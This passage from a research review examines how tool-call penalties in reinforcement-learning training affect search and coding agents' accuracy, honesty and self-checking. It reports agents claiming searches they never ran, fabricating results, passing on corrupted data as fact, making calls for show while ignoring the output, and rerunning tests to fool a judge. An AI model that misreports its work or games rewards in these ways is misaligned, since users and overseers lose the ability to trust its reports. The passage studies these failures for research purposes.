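| Lin and colleagues, 3B Qwen, seven question sets | 1.64 | 0.77 | −4.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B with PPO, Natural Questions | 1.74 | 1.01 | −4.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B with PPO, Natural Questions | 3.28 | 1.04 | −0.3 |
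| Chen and colleagues, 7B, HotpotQA | 3.49 | 1.99 | +3.5 |
| *AdaTIR*, 3B, seven question sets | 1.00 | 0.95 | +1.3 |
| *AdaTIR*, 7B, grade-school mathematics | 0.83 | 0.02 | +1.8 |
| *ToolSciVer*, scientific claims | 1.05 | 0.74 | +4.2, +5.1 |

These are all small models by current standards, and nearly all the tests have short answers that a program or another model can mark right or wrong. An agent writing a long research report might lose more or less accuracy. Few of the experiments repeat a training run. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen with three random seeds and found little variation, but the seeds changed only how one trained model sampled its answers. Wang and colleagues saw EM change by nine points when they just doubled the scale of the reward, so a gap of four or five points between two runs needs other evidence to support it. Lin and colleagues' experiments provide some, because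 accuracy dropped consistently across two model families.

Neither model size nor training algorithm separates the agents that lost accuracy under a penalty from those that didn't. Size appears to matter in Wang and colleagues' results, but *ProMMSearchAgent*'s 7B model lost accuracy on all five sets, while *AdaTIR*'s 3B model mostly kept its accuracy. Wang and colleagues' 3B agent did badly with PPO and well with GRPO, but Lin and colleagues and *ProMMSearchAgent* found their losses with GRPO.

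Nor does the strength of the charge. Chen and colleagues multiply the reward for a right answer by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(m - m_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of the group's attempts that are wrong, $m$ is the number of calls and $m_{\min}$ is the fewest in any right attempt. If every attempt succeeds and one needed no tools, a single call cuts the reward to 0.37, a far harsher penalty than 0.05. If three quarters of the attempts fail, the same call cuts it only to 0.84. The charge is severe on easy questions and mild on hard ones. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that making it much stronger lowered accuracy.

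What the tool provides seems to matter more. With practice, a model can do grade-school arithmetic without a code interpreter, and a model checking a claim against a chart already has the chart, but neither helps with a fact the model never learned. *AdaTIR* gives this need for outside knowledge as one reason its charge removed so few searches when the paper moved from mathematics to factual questions.

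The loss of accuracy also depends on how many searches the agent can spare. Wang and colleagues' 7B agent could drop two searches per question and still have one left. Lin and colleagues' agent went from an average of fewer than two searches per question to fewer than one, so it must have answered at least 23% of questions without searching.

*CARE-PO* gives the most direct evidence on how many calls agents can do without, because it tests the same agents, trained with a charge on calls, on two kinds of task. It trained Qwen3.5 models with its own version of OTC. On GAIA, a set of long tasks that can involve web pages, files and code, the 9-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 8.26 to 5.01 per task and its success rate went from 40.2% to 40.6%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its calls fell from 5.64 to 2.24 and its success rate from 75.8% to 70.6%. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose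 slightly on GAIA but fell from 45.2% to 30.6% on HotpotQA, where it made 0.77 calls per question after training.

*CARE-PO*'s explanation is that most of the shorter questions need two facts, so an agent can cut few calls before it starts dropping ones it needs. On GAIA, a judge model rated 68% of the agents' calls as unnecessary. The comparison is weak because its baseline is an untrained model, not one trained without a penalty. Accuracy on GAIA may have held steady partly because the ordinary benefit of training offset a loss from the penalty.

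## Whether unsearched answers are presented as knowledge

An accuracy score doesn't show whether an agent admits that it hasn't searched. If an agent answers the "Curious" question incorrectly from memory, it scores zero whether it writes "possibly Houston, but I haven't looked it up", "Houston", or "I searched, and the answer is Houston". Yet the user can tell from the first reply that the answer is unchecked, and in the third the agent has made up a search. An agent that wrote "I searched and found McComb" without searching would get full marks.

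Exact-match scoring can discourage hedging. An answer field that reads "possibly McComb" doesn't match the reference "McComb", so a correct guess scores only if the agent leaves the hedge out of that field.

### Which of these replies is dishonest

Whether an unsearched answer is honest depends on what honesty means for a language model. On one view, a speaker is honest when its assertions match its beliefs. By that definition, answering "Houston" is an honest mistake if the model's internal state favors Houston, and dishonest if that state indicates doubt. The mismatch is sometimes visible in the transcript. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that questioned a corrupted tool result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning.

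On another view, belief doesn't matter, and an agent's flat statements should be right as often as their tone implies. This can only be judged over many answers. Nearly two thirds of the answers that AdaSearch's penalized Qwen agent gave without searching were wrong. If the agent stated them as facts, it failed badly by this standard, whatever it "believed". A stricter view counts every false statement as a failure, but it no longer distinguishes honesty from accuracy.

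Misreporting what was checked is a failure on all of these views, and it should be avoidable, because the record of the model's calls is normally in its context. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page without having taken the snapshot needed to see it. The agent then put two flights in the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with realistic constraints and found that they guessed, simulated results, concealed problems and fabricated documents. Strict output formats made this much more frequent.

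A bare answer such as "Houston" is harder to classify when the user knows the agent has a search engine. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a user who reads "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline" also trusts that the agent opened the mailbox, and usually can't check. An unsearched answer can mislead in the same way without a false claim about searching. Showing the user how many searches the agent ran would remove most of that problem.

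### Searching doesn't guarantee doubt

An agent's stated confidence would help users spot guesses if it were low when the agent skipped a search and high when it had evidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three conditions: answering from memory, using a tool when prompted to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning. They then averaged the model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

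| Questions and tool | Memory only | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Retrieved pages are noisy and often look relevant, while a program that crashes or prints an unexpected number gives the model reason to doubt its answer.

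The memory column is the most relevant to a search penalty. An agent that skips the search might sound slightly less sure than one that searched, but an average confidence of 0.86 to 0.88 in wrong answers would do little to alert users to the errors.

Tools that return bad data cause confident errors too. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6–26% of runs ended with a wrong answer asserted as fact. The agents typically accepted the faulty data when they first received it, without retrying the tool or flagging the data.

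### Credit for each call, with no charge

Training can reduce both searches and confident errors. The best evidence comes from CARL (Competence-Aware Reinforcement Learning), a Microsoft AI method described in *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026). CARL uses the same reward as Search-R1, with no penalty for tool calls, but changes how much of that reward each step receives.

The software divides an attempt into segments at the points where a tool call begins or ends. In one segment the model writes a query. In the next it reads the result and condenses it into a short note, which replaces the raw text. The last segment is the answer. At each boundary a critic, a small network attached to the language model, estimates the chance $V$ that the final answer will be right. The advantage of a segment is the change in that estimate:

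$$A_k = \begin{cases} V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k) & \text{for a query or a note} \\ R - V(s_k) & \text{for the final answer} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_k$ is the text when segment $k$ begins and $R$ is the reward. The table shows two invented attempts at a question the model can rarely answer from memory.

| Segment | Note keeps the key fact | Note drops the key fact |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.2 → 0.7, advantage +0.5 | 0.2 → 0.7, advantage +0.5 |
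| Note | 0.7 → 0.8, advantage +0.1 | 0.7 → 0.3, advantage −0.4 |
| Answer | Right, advantage +0.2 | Wrong, advantage −0.3 |
| Total | +0.8 | −0.2 |

The good query gets positive credit even in the attempt that failed. Under GRPO, every segment of that attempt would share one negative advantage.

This all depends on the critic making good estimates, so Kumar and colleagues train it before reinforcement learning begins. They first have the untrained model answer each question five times from memory, and treat the question as within its knowledge if any answer is right. Then they collect 32,000 attempts, half with tools forbidden and half with tools required, and train the critic to predict which ones succeed. Given one question within the 7B model's knowledge and one beyond it, the critic rates the first higher about 93% of the time.

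An annotator later examined cases in which a search had found the answer. The critic's estimate rose in 79% of the cases where the note kept the answer and fell in 72% of the cases where the note lost it.

It isn't obvious why such an agent would search less without a penalty for searching. If search and memory are equally reliable on a question, searching doesn't change the estimated chance of a right answer, so it receives no credit. Training discourages a search only when searching makes a right answer less likely, for instance because a poor passage misleads the model. CARL trained with a keyword search engine, and some of its reduction in searches may depend on that engine being worse than memory on familiar questions, so a better engine could make the reduction smaller.

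In the published tests, on about 370 questions that the 7B model could answer from memory, CARL used a tool 38.6% of the time, compared with 82.6% for Search-R1 trained with PPO, a reduction of 53%. CARL also answered more of these questions correctly (87.0% against 77.2%). On questions the model could not answer from memory, CARL used tools slightly more often than Search-R1 (97.8% against 95.4%). A question counted as answerable if the model got it right at least once in five attempts, so it could have qualified through a lucky guess. However, the gap on answerable questions remained in a 3B test limited to those the model had answered correctly all five times.

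### Nine percent confidently wrong

Kumar and colleagues also measured how often each agent gave a confident wrong answer to 200 questions that the untrained model had failed in all five memory-only attempts.

| Agent | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 62% | 68% |
| Untrained, optional tools | 41% | 50% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 24% | 32% |
| CARL | 9% | 14% |

They credit the improvement to an agent that searches instead of guessing. That reasonably explains the drop from 62% to 24%, but not most of the drop from 24% to 9%. Both trained 7B agents searched on more than 95% of questions of this kind. If the 200 questions are typical, Search-R1 skipped the search on fewer than 5% of them, so at least ten of the 15 points came from answers given after a search. CARL probably wrote better queries and took better notes.

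The 9% also counts only confident errors. The paper doesn't define "confident" or report how many of the 200 answers were right. Judging from CARL's other scores, it correctly answers only about 28% of questions beyond its memory, so more than 60% of its replies would be neither right nor confidently wrong. These could be abstentions, hedged answers, or errors that the annotators didn't class as confident. Most are unlikely to be abstentions, since the reward gives nothing for them.

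Kumar and colleagues say the comparison with Search-R1 isolates the effect of crediting each segment separately, but elsewhere in the paper they warn that the two methods differ in other ways, including the notes that replace raw search results. In a cleaner test of accuracy, they kept CARL's design but scored each segment against the final outcome, and the 3B model's average on the three search sets fell from 35.4% to 26.0%. They report no such test for confident errors.

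So an agent can search much less on familiar questions without presenting more guesses as knowledge on unfamiliar ones. This is evidence against the idea that reducing tool calls must make an agent less honest. It isn't direct evidence about tool-call penalties, because CARL didn't use one.

### When a search makes abstention less likely

Search can also make an agent less likely to say it doesn't know. The main evidence is *Over-Searching in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Xie and colleagues, which appeared at a conference in March 2026. Some of its 1,188 questions are unanswerable because they ask about the future, rest on a false premise, or leave out necessary context. The study matched each kind with answerable questions of similar length and meaning. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is paired with a version that specifies the country. The nine models could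 make up to ten searches per question, and another model judged the replies.

The judge counted a reply as abstaining if it declined to answer, asked for clarification or gave an essential caveat, so a failure to abstain is close to a confident wrong answer.

| Average, percent | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right on answerable questions, all nine models | 55.5 | 68.8 |
| Abstained on unanswerable questions, all nine models | 53.6 | 47.7 |
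| Abstained on unanswerable questions, without Hermes3-3B | 52.7 | 50.2 |

Nearly every model abstained less with search, as expected, but for most the drop was small. Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for more than half of the total drop, with its abstention rate falling from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points, though one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more with search. (The paper gives the nine-model abstention average without search as 54.7%, but the individual scores average 53.6%.)

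Xie and colleagues trace models' failure to abstain on unanswerable questions to what search engines return. Web pages and encyclopedias record what people know and seldom mention that a question has no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions pointed to a problem with the question. Models abstained almost every time when all the documents did so, but far less often when most seemed to support an answer.

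Fewer searches could therefore make an agent more honest on questions that no search can settle, if the model would have recognized the problem without searching. Removing search altogether is a poor way to get that benefit. Averaged over the nine models, it raises abstention on unanswerable questions by 5.9 points but lowers accuracy on answerable ones by 13.3 points. If a developer values the two equally, removing search is worthwhile only when more than about 69% of questions are unanswerable.

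Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable worked much better. In a test of six models with search available, it raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points. It also cut the cost of a correct response by about a quarter.

A tool-call penalty that applies only to correct answers is also poorly suited to reducing these searches. Under an ordinary answer reward, no answer to an unanswerable question counts as correct, so the agent can search ten times without penalty. The penalty could still help indirectly if a habit of searching less carried over from other questions.

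### What AdaSearch's tests leave out

Lin and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison, between an agent trained with a tool-call penalty and one trained without it. On questions that nobody can answer, the penalized agent searched less than half as often as the other, but the test scored only whether an agent searched. It would count an agent as correct if it searched and then invented an answer, and as wrong if it said at once that nobody can know. Xie and colleagues, who drew some of their questions from the same source, instead treat a search on such a question as wasted. The penalized agent didn't search on 56.7% of the questions, and in those cases it may have admitted that it didn't know, made up an answer, or done some of each.

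Another of their tests comes closer to measuring stated doubt. Two judge models read 500 transcripts from each agent and looked for explicit reasoning about what the agent knew that ended in a clear verdict on whether it knew enough. They found it in 7.4% and 7.0% of the unpenalized agent's transcripts and in 17.2% and 20.6% of the penalized agent's. The penalty may have caused the increase, but so may the penalized agent's prompt, which told it to make every search count. The test also doesn't require the verdict to be correct, so an agent that wrote "I know this" and then wrongly answered "Houston" would pass.

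Penalizing searches could also make an agent's doubt visible, because the agent would have reason to search only when it doubts its memory, whereas an agent that searches every time reveals nothing about its doubt. MASH, a method from Gul and colleagues (2025), penalizes excessive searching, which according to Xuan and colleagues encourages abstention. Xuan and colleagues used MASH and ordinary Search-R1 as baselines. On all three models tested, agents they rewarded directly for accurate confidence matched confidence to accuracy better than the baselines did. But their measures pool searched and unsearched answers, and don't include abstention or false claims of having checked.

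### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to vary only the search penalty and count abstentions, confident errors and false claims of having checked. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run at the scale of AdaSearch. Every agent would start from the same model and train on the same questions, with the same group size and a prompt that permits "I don't know". The penalty per search (say 0, 0.05 or 0.1) and the penalty for a wrong answer (0 or 1) would vary independently. Each of the six combinations would need several training runs, because single runs can differ by several points for no clear reason.

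The test questions should include some the model can answer from memory, some that need a search, some whose evidence the researchers have removed from the search engine, and some with no answer at all. For each reply, researchers would record:

- whether the agent searched
- whether it was right, abstained, was wrong with a stated doubt, or was wrong without one
- whether its account of what it had looked up matched the log of its calls.

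They should then make the agent search on the questions it had skipped, to find out which confident errors a search would have prevented.

If the tool-call penalty causes confident errors, they should increase with the size of the penalty even when wrong answers aren't penalized, mostly on questions where the agent stopped searching. If the answer reward causes them, they should barely change with the tool-call penalty and should fall sharply once wrong answers are penalized. If agents learn the limits of their memory from the tool-call penalty, those trained with it should abstain more accurately when researchers turn the search engine off.

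The test would need more than the 200 questions Kumar and colleagues used. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in confident errors from 24% to 29% requires about 1,200 questions per agent, before allowing for differences between training runs.

Agents trained with an exact-match reward may not learn to claim falsely that they searched, because the claim earns them nothing. The claim can earn reward when a human or model grader prefers answers that sound well researched. If each real search is also penalized, an agent can satisfy that grader with the smallest penalty by claiming a search it never ran.

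## Whether agents stop checking their work

A penalty on tool calls is most likely to eliminate the searches an agent makes when it already has an answer. In the "Curious" transcript, the agent had already found McComb, Mississippi, when it ran its third search, which Jin and colleagues interpret as self-verification. That search didn't change the answer, and a penalty of 0.05 per call would have lowered the attempt's score for it. Any check that confirms an answer looks unnecessary afterward, but the agent has to decide whether to run it while the answer might still be wrong.

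### What a check is worth

Let $e$ be the chance that a draft answer is wrong and $q$ the chance that a check finds and fixes the error. The check raises the chance of a right answer by $eq$, so with a subtracted charge of $\lambda$ it pays when

$$eq > \lambda$$

Suppose that a correct draft earns a reward of 1, 5% of drafts are wrong, and a check fixes 80% of the errors. The check then adds 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the expected reward. The agent should run it if the penalty is 0.02, but submit the draft unchecked if the penalty is 0.1.

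Applying the penalty only when the answer is right hardly changes this. With a penalty of 0.1, checking earns an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, while skipping the check earns 0.95. The rule helps preserve searches on hard questions because failed attempts aren't penalized, but an agent checks an answer that is probably right already, so it is penalized for the check 99% of the time.

A check can also turn a right draft into a wrong one. If this happens 2% of the time, the check's value falls from 0.04 to 0.021, and at a little over 4% its value is zero. Search agents are vulnerable to this, since a few planted copies of a false claim overturned most of the right answers in Yang and colleagues' tests.

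GRPO's normalization makes training much less favorable to a useful check. Suppose a group has eight attempts at such a question, four with a check and four without, and their errors are independent. In 78% of groups, all eight answers are right, and the checked attempts get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, however small the charge. In another 16%, only one unchecked answer is wrong, so the checked attempts get about +0.38 and the unchecked ones average −0.38. Over all groups, a checked attempt's advantage averages about 1.45 less than an unchecked one's, even if the charge is 0.001, a fortieth of the check's benefit. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the spread would favor the check at any charge below 0.04. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company leaves out the division when training its coding model, to avoid this kind of distortion.

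So far, the only loss counted from a wrong answer is the point the agent failed to earn. In use, an undetected error may do far more harm, for example when a wrong dosage reaches a patient or a bad patch reaches customers. If each undetected error does extra harm $h$, measured in units of one right answer, the check is worth $eq(1+h)$. The table assumes the charge equals the real cost of the call.

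| Extra harm from an undetected error | Value of the check | Net value, charge 0.02 | Net value, charge 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| 9 | 0.40 | +0.38 | +0.30 |
| 99 | 4.00 | +3.98 | +3.90 |

An agent trained on an ordinary outcome reward learns the behavior in the table's first row, however much harm a wrong answer does in use. With a tool-call penalty of 0.1, the user would want the agent to check once the extra harm from a wrong answer exceeds 1.5. Penalizing wrong answers in training would move the agent toward the behavior in the lower rows. It would also reward a check that finds an error the agent can't fix, if the agent then declines to answer.

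### Measures that count a successful check as waste

Common measures of wasted calls are based on the outcome of the search. In HiPRAG, Wu and colleagues label a search as over-search when the model's unaided answer agrees with what the agent concluded from the search. A check that confirms a correct draft also fits this definition. With the error rates above, the two answers would agree in 96% of cases, including 95% in which the check confirmed a correct draft and 1% in which it failed to correct a wrong one. Only the 4% of checks that changed the answer would not be labeled over-search, and the agent cannot know in advance which those will be.

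Penalizing calls beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt has the same effect, because if one correct attempt skipped the check, the check counts as an excess call for the whole group. The penalty in Chen and colleagues' *Learning When Not to Act* is largest on easy questions, where a check is least likely to change the answer. If 5% of attempts fail and a correct one needed no tools, one confirming call cuts the reward for a correct answer from 1 to about 0.40, a penalty of about 0.60 for a check worth 0.04.

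Researchers can instead judge a test run by what the agent could have learned from it at the time. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, studied 1,200 runs of two coding agents, Claude Code and the simpler Mini-SWE-Agent, the latter with three different models. They counted test runs as waste only if the agent repeated the same test without changing its patch in between. In one case, Claude Code ran the same test eight times on unchanged code and kept hitting the same module error. Such repeats occurred in 50–83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, but accounted for at most 5.4% of the average task cost. By this definition, a test that the agent runs only once between edits is never waste, even if it passes.

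Their measure of needless reading is less reliable. It flags any read whose content an earlier read had already covered, which happened in 64–92% of tasks. Some of those reads came right after an edit. Mini-SWE-Agent edits files with shell commands that can fail silently. Its three versions reread code next to an edit 274–374 times each, compared with 56 times for Claude Code, whose editing tool displays the result. If an edit fails, the file hasn't changed, so the reread that reveals the failure returns text the agent has already seen and would seem to count as needless.

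On short factual questions, which researchers have used to test most penalties, the hindsight labels seem to be mostly right. A second query to the same search engine often returns the same pages, so it catches few errors. If the check in the example caught 10% of errors instead of 80%, it would be worth only 0.005. Wang and colleagues' 7B agent fits this pattern. On Natural Questions it made 2.24 fewer searches per question and lost 0.3 points of accuracy, so each dropped search was worth about 0.0013 on average. Some of those searches were probably checks, and even a penalty of 0.02 would justify dropping them. A wrong answer to a trivia question also does little harm. This reasoning is a poor guide to work where errors do serious harm and a check, such as a test suite, doesn't share the draft's mistakes.

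### Calls made for show

Agents can also call tools and ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The agent earns a high reward for well-formed calls and correct answers, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return.

Their main example is DeepResearcher, an agent that learned to search and browse the live web. When they retrained it with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. They see this as a collapse into one habit. The result is suggestive, but an agent that can answer from search snippets has little need to open pages.

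In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on to its next step. They say this happened consistently across queries, but they print only one example and give no rate.

The paper attributes empty tool calls to rewards for calling tools. But the reward it describes has only two terms, one for correct format and one for a right answer, and neither rewards individual calls. It is more likely that agents make empty calls because nothing in the reward penalizes them. A penalty on each call would discourage empty ones, since they would lower the score and never raise it.

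The proposed remedy makes the agent show that it used the evidence. Each retrieved item gets an identifier, and after every tool call the agent must state whether the result was helpful and cite the items it relied on. Valid citations are rewarded. The training program also picks one step, replaces the cited text with something irrelevant, and rewards the agent by the resulting drop in its probability of judging the result helpful. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no drop gives no reward. If the agent had called the result unhelpful, the program instead inserts a plausible passage and rewards a rise in that probability. A final reward term first favors answers that the cited evidence supports, then shifts toward correct answers as the agent improves.

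The trained 7B agent beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, by 4 to 11 points as graded by another model. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool on a biomedical test, their agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The new agent had the advantage of training first on transcripts written by GPT-5. This can't explain the whole gain, because the same model trained only on those transcripts did far worse than either agent.

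The swap tests the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its final answer, so an agent could learn to judge pages honestly and still answer from memory. The reward also gives the agent a strong incentive to search, even for facts it already knows, such as the capital of France. The total is the average of the citation, sensitivity and answer terms, and an attempt without a tool call gets zero for the first two. Late in training, when the answer term depends almost entirely on correctness, a right answer from memory earns about a third of a point. A wrong answer after a properly cited search earns about the same, even if the agent showed no sensitivity to the evidence.

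Penalties and bonuses based on the number of calls therefore treat a check that would have caught an error the same as one the agent would have ignored. Bonuses also reward the easiest qualifying call as much as a careful one. Rewards for testing code have similar problems. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a method that rewards coding agents for steps such as repeated attempts to fix and retest, warns that an agent can rerun one test command several times to fool the model judging it. The method therefore uses fixed rules that subtract a point for patterns such as consecutive repeats. These rules never add points, so the agent can't gain any by gaming them.

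 The penalty in *Lean4AgenticRL* is itself a charge on calls, but one that spares the first run of a test.

### Tests and rereading in coding agents

Coding agents are a better place to look for skipped checks, because they can run tests and a bad patch can cause serious problems. There is little evidence on them, though. No developer appears to have published how often an agent runs tests or reads files with and without a penalty on turns, time or tokens. There seems to be even less evidence on computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs through the screen.

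Agents can learn to check their work more when training doesn't penalize tool calls. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 programming tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, and their published settings list no penalty for calls or length. Between early and late training, the agent's reads and searches before its first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1 per attempt, and the number of different checks it ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. Fewer turns don't necessarily mean less care. On one outside test, which asks for whole programs, the agent read more before editing but finished in 123 turns instead of 155.

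Ye and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the agent. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). If the checks caused the whole difference, they were worth about 0.04 per attempt, as in the worked example, and a total penalty of 0.1 for them would be too high. But the attempts with checks may have been better in other ways.

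Some developers regard the growth in checking as a fault. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that large-scale reinforcement learning led their coding model to do "excessive self-verification" and take many turns. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, and they object partly because users may have to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. They also list avoiding unnecessary unit tests among the improvements over the previous model. They give no counts and don't say whether a tool-call penalty caused that improvement.

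Many of the tests that agents write may be unnecessary. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When a revised prompt told the models not to write tests, Kimi solved 13 fewer issues and made 16.6 fewer calls per issue, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer issues. Neither loss was statistically significant, though the confidence interval for Kimi includes a drop of up to 6.4 percentage points.

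If the result is taken at face value, each call that Kimi saved had added about 0.0016 of a solved issue, far below the penalties of 0.02 and 0.1 in the worked example. But the agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly, so the experiment measures the value of only one kind of check, writing new test files. It also changed the prompt rather than the training, and an agent that learns during training to avoid calls might drop the other kinds of check as well.

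Several coding agents have trained with charges on length, and their developers report little about checking. Cursor's penalty combines tokens, tool calls and turns into one measure of effort, $x$, and the cost of a little more effort is

$$(1+kx)^{-q}$$

where $k$ and $q$ are positive settings ($q$ here has nothing to do with the catch rate). With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, values chosen for illustration, extra effort costs a tenth as much after 99 units as at the start. A final test run is therefore cheap at the end of a long job and expensive on a quick fix. Cursor reports that such penalties taught the model to make several calls in parallel, but gives no figures on testing. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, describes a penalty that starts only when a successful attempt exceeds a free allowance of tokens, so a check within the allowance costs nothing. It too leaves testing out of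 its published results on the penalty.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It trains an agent to judge code, and warns that a length penalty applied all the time can reduce exploration. In a comparison run with that kind of penalty, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the paper's measure of "hack success" fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. Some of the lost turns were probably checks, but the figures don't separate them from other work. The paper's main method penalizes only long attempts that score at least 0.9, and only when at least a quarter of the group shares the top score.

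The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* is mildly reassuring, though it covers a penalty on reasoning length rather than on tool calls. It reports that small models trained on mathematics with this penalty showed some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing too concerning.

The clearest report of harm is *Introducing SWE-Check* (2026), in which Feng, Ling and colleagues trained a model to find bugs in a code change while the programmer waits. They estimated each attempt's running time from its tokens and tool-calling turns, then based the penalty on the share of test users who would have switched to something else by then. When they applied this penalty from the start of training, alongside the reward for finding bugs, the model tended to become very fast and shallow, and it "missed real bugs". They published no scores for those runs.

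Training for bug detection first and adding the penalty in a shorter second phase gave a stronger model. During the second phase, Feng and colleagues saw almost no loss of performance at first, then a more noticeable loss as the model got even faster. This is consistent with the penalty first removing unnecessary work and then starting to remove the checks that find bugs.

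## Whether a better-aimed reward avoids the trade

The developers of SWE-Check got a stronger model by adding their penalty late in training. Other researchers have tried to penalize only the useless calls. Most report large cuts in calls with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Comparing thrift only among right answers

Yan, who argues that a mild penalty washes out when it shares one reward with accuracy, keeps the two apart. HDPO (Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization), the method behind Alibaba's image-and-text model Metis, computes two advantages instead of one. For each group of attempts, the training program does the following:

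1. It scores every attempt for accuracy and format, and computes the usual GRPO advantage across the whole group.
2. It gives each right attempt a thrift score of $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of tool calls. No calls score 1, one call scores 0.5 and two score 0.33.
3. It computes a second advantage from the thrift scores, comparing right attempts only with other right attempts. If fewer than two are right, this advantage is zero.
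4. It updates the model on both advantages, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.15 on thrift.

Apart from GRPO's cap on the size of each update, this amounts to

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{accuracy}} + 0.15\,A_i^{\text{thrift}}$$

The table applies it to the two groups of eight used earlier to show what normalization does to a gated charge.

| Group | Attempt | Gated charge of 0.1 | HDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
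| All right | Right, no search | +1.73 | +0.26 |
| All right | Right, one search | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| Mixed | Right, no search | +0.95 | +1.07 |
| Mixed | Right, one search | +0.73 | +0.70 |
| Mixed | Wrong | −1.29 | −1.29 |

Under the gated charge, skipping the search is worth 2.31 in one group and 0.22 in the other. Under HDPO it is worth about 0.35 in both, so the developer controls how much skipping is rewarded.

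HDPO also makes guessing less attractive. In the earlier example of one guess among seven successful searches, GRPO favored the guess once memory was right more than half the time. With HDPO, a right guess earns 0.15 × 2.65 and a wrong one loses 2.65, so memory has to be right about 87% of the time before guessing is favored. With two guesses in the group, the threshold is 89%.

Yan reports that tool use fell from 98% under ordinary GRPO to 2%, while accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.1 points on all five tests in the direct comparison. But few of the questions seem to have needed a tool. The published scores cover fine detail in pictures, documents and charts, and mathematics. On V* Bench, a test of visual detail, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model got 86.4% right without tools, and Metis got 91.1%. There are no scores for a search benchmark, although 36% of the reinforcement-learning questions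 were search-oriented. Metis can still search when it has to, as in one published example where it recognizes the Tomb of Cyrus in a photograph and looks up the width of the chamber, but one example doesn't show how often it guesses at such facts.

The paper's largest gain is also hard to reconcile with its headline result that Metis calls tools on only 2% of questions. On WeMath, Metis scored 65.2% against the untrained model's 38.8%, and Yan attributes the gain to its use of Python. Tool calls at that rate can't explain a 26-point gain, so either Metis used code far more often on WeMath or the gain had another cause.

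The weight on making fewer tool calls still needs tuning. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered all five scores, though four stayed above ordinary GRPO's. On V* Bench, weights of 0, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 scored 88.7, 88.0, 91.1 and 87.4, and this variation looks at least partly like noise. The system prompt also instructs Metis not to call tools to confirm what it already knows, so the method does little to ease concerns about skipped checks.

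### Judging every step

HiPRAG replaces the count of calls with a verdict on each step. Wu and colleagues make the agent write its work as separate steps, each with or without a search. A judge model flags over-search by the test described earlier, comparing the agent's conclusion from each search with the model's unaided answer to the same query. A second judge checks the facts and logic of each step without a search. A false one counts as under-search. With the published settings, the reward is

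$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.4 \times \dfrac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}} & \text{right answer, correct format} \\[1.5ex] 0.2 & \text{wrong answer, correct format} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model in the "Curious" transcript could have placed McComb in Mississippi without searching. Two of its three searches are then good steps, and the attempt scores 1.27. Without the unnecessary search, it would score 1.4. An agent could also raise its score by adding true but trivial steps, because the bonus depends on the proportion of steps that are good.

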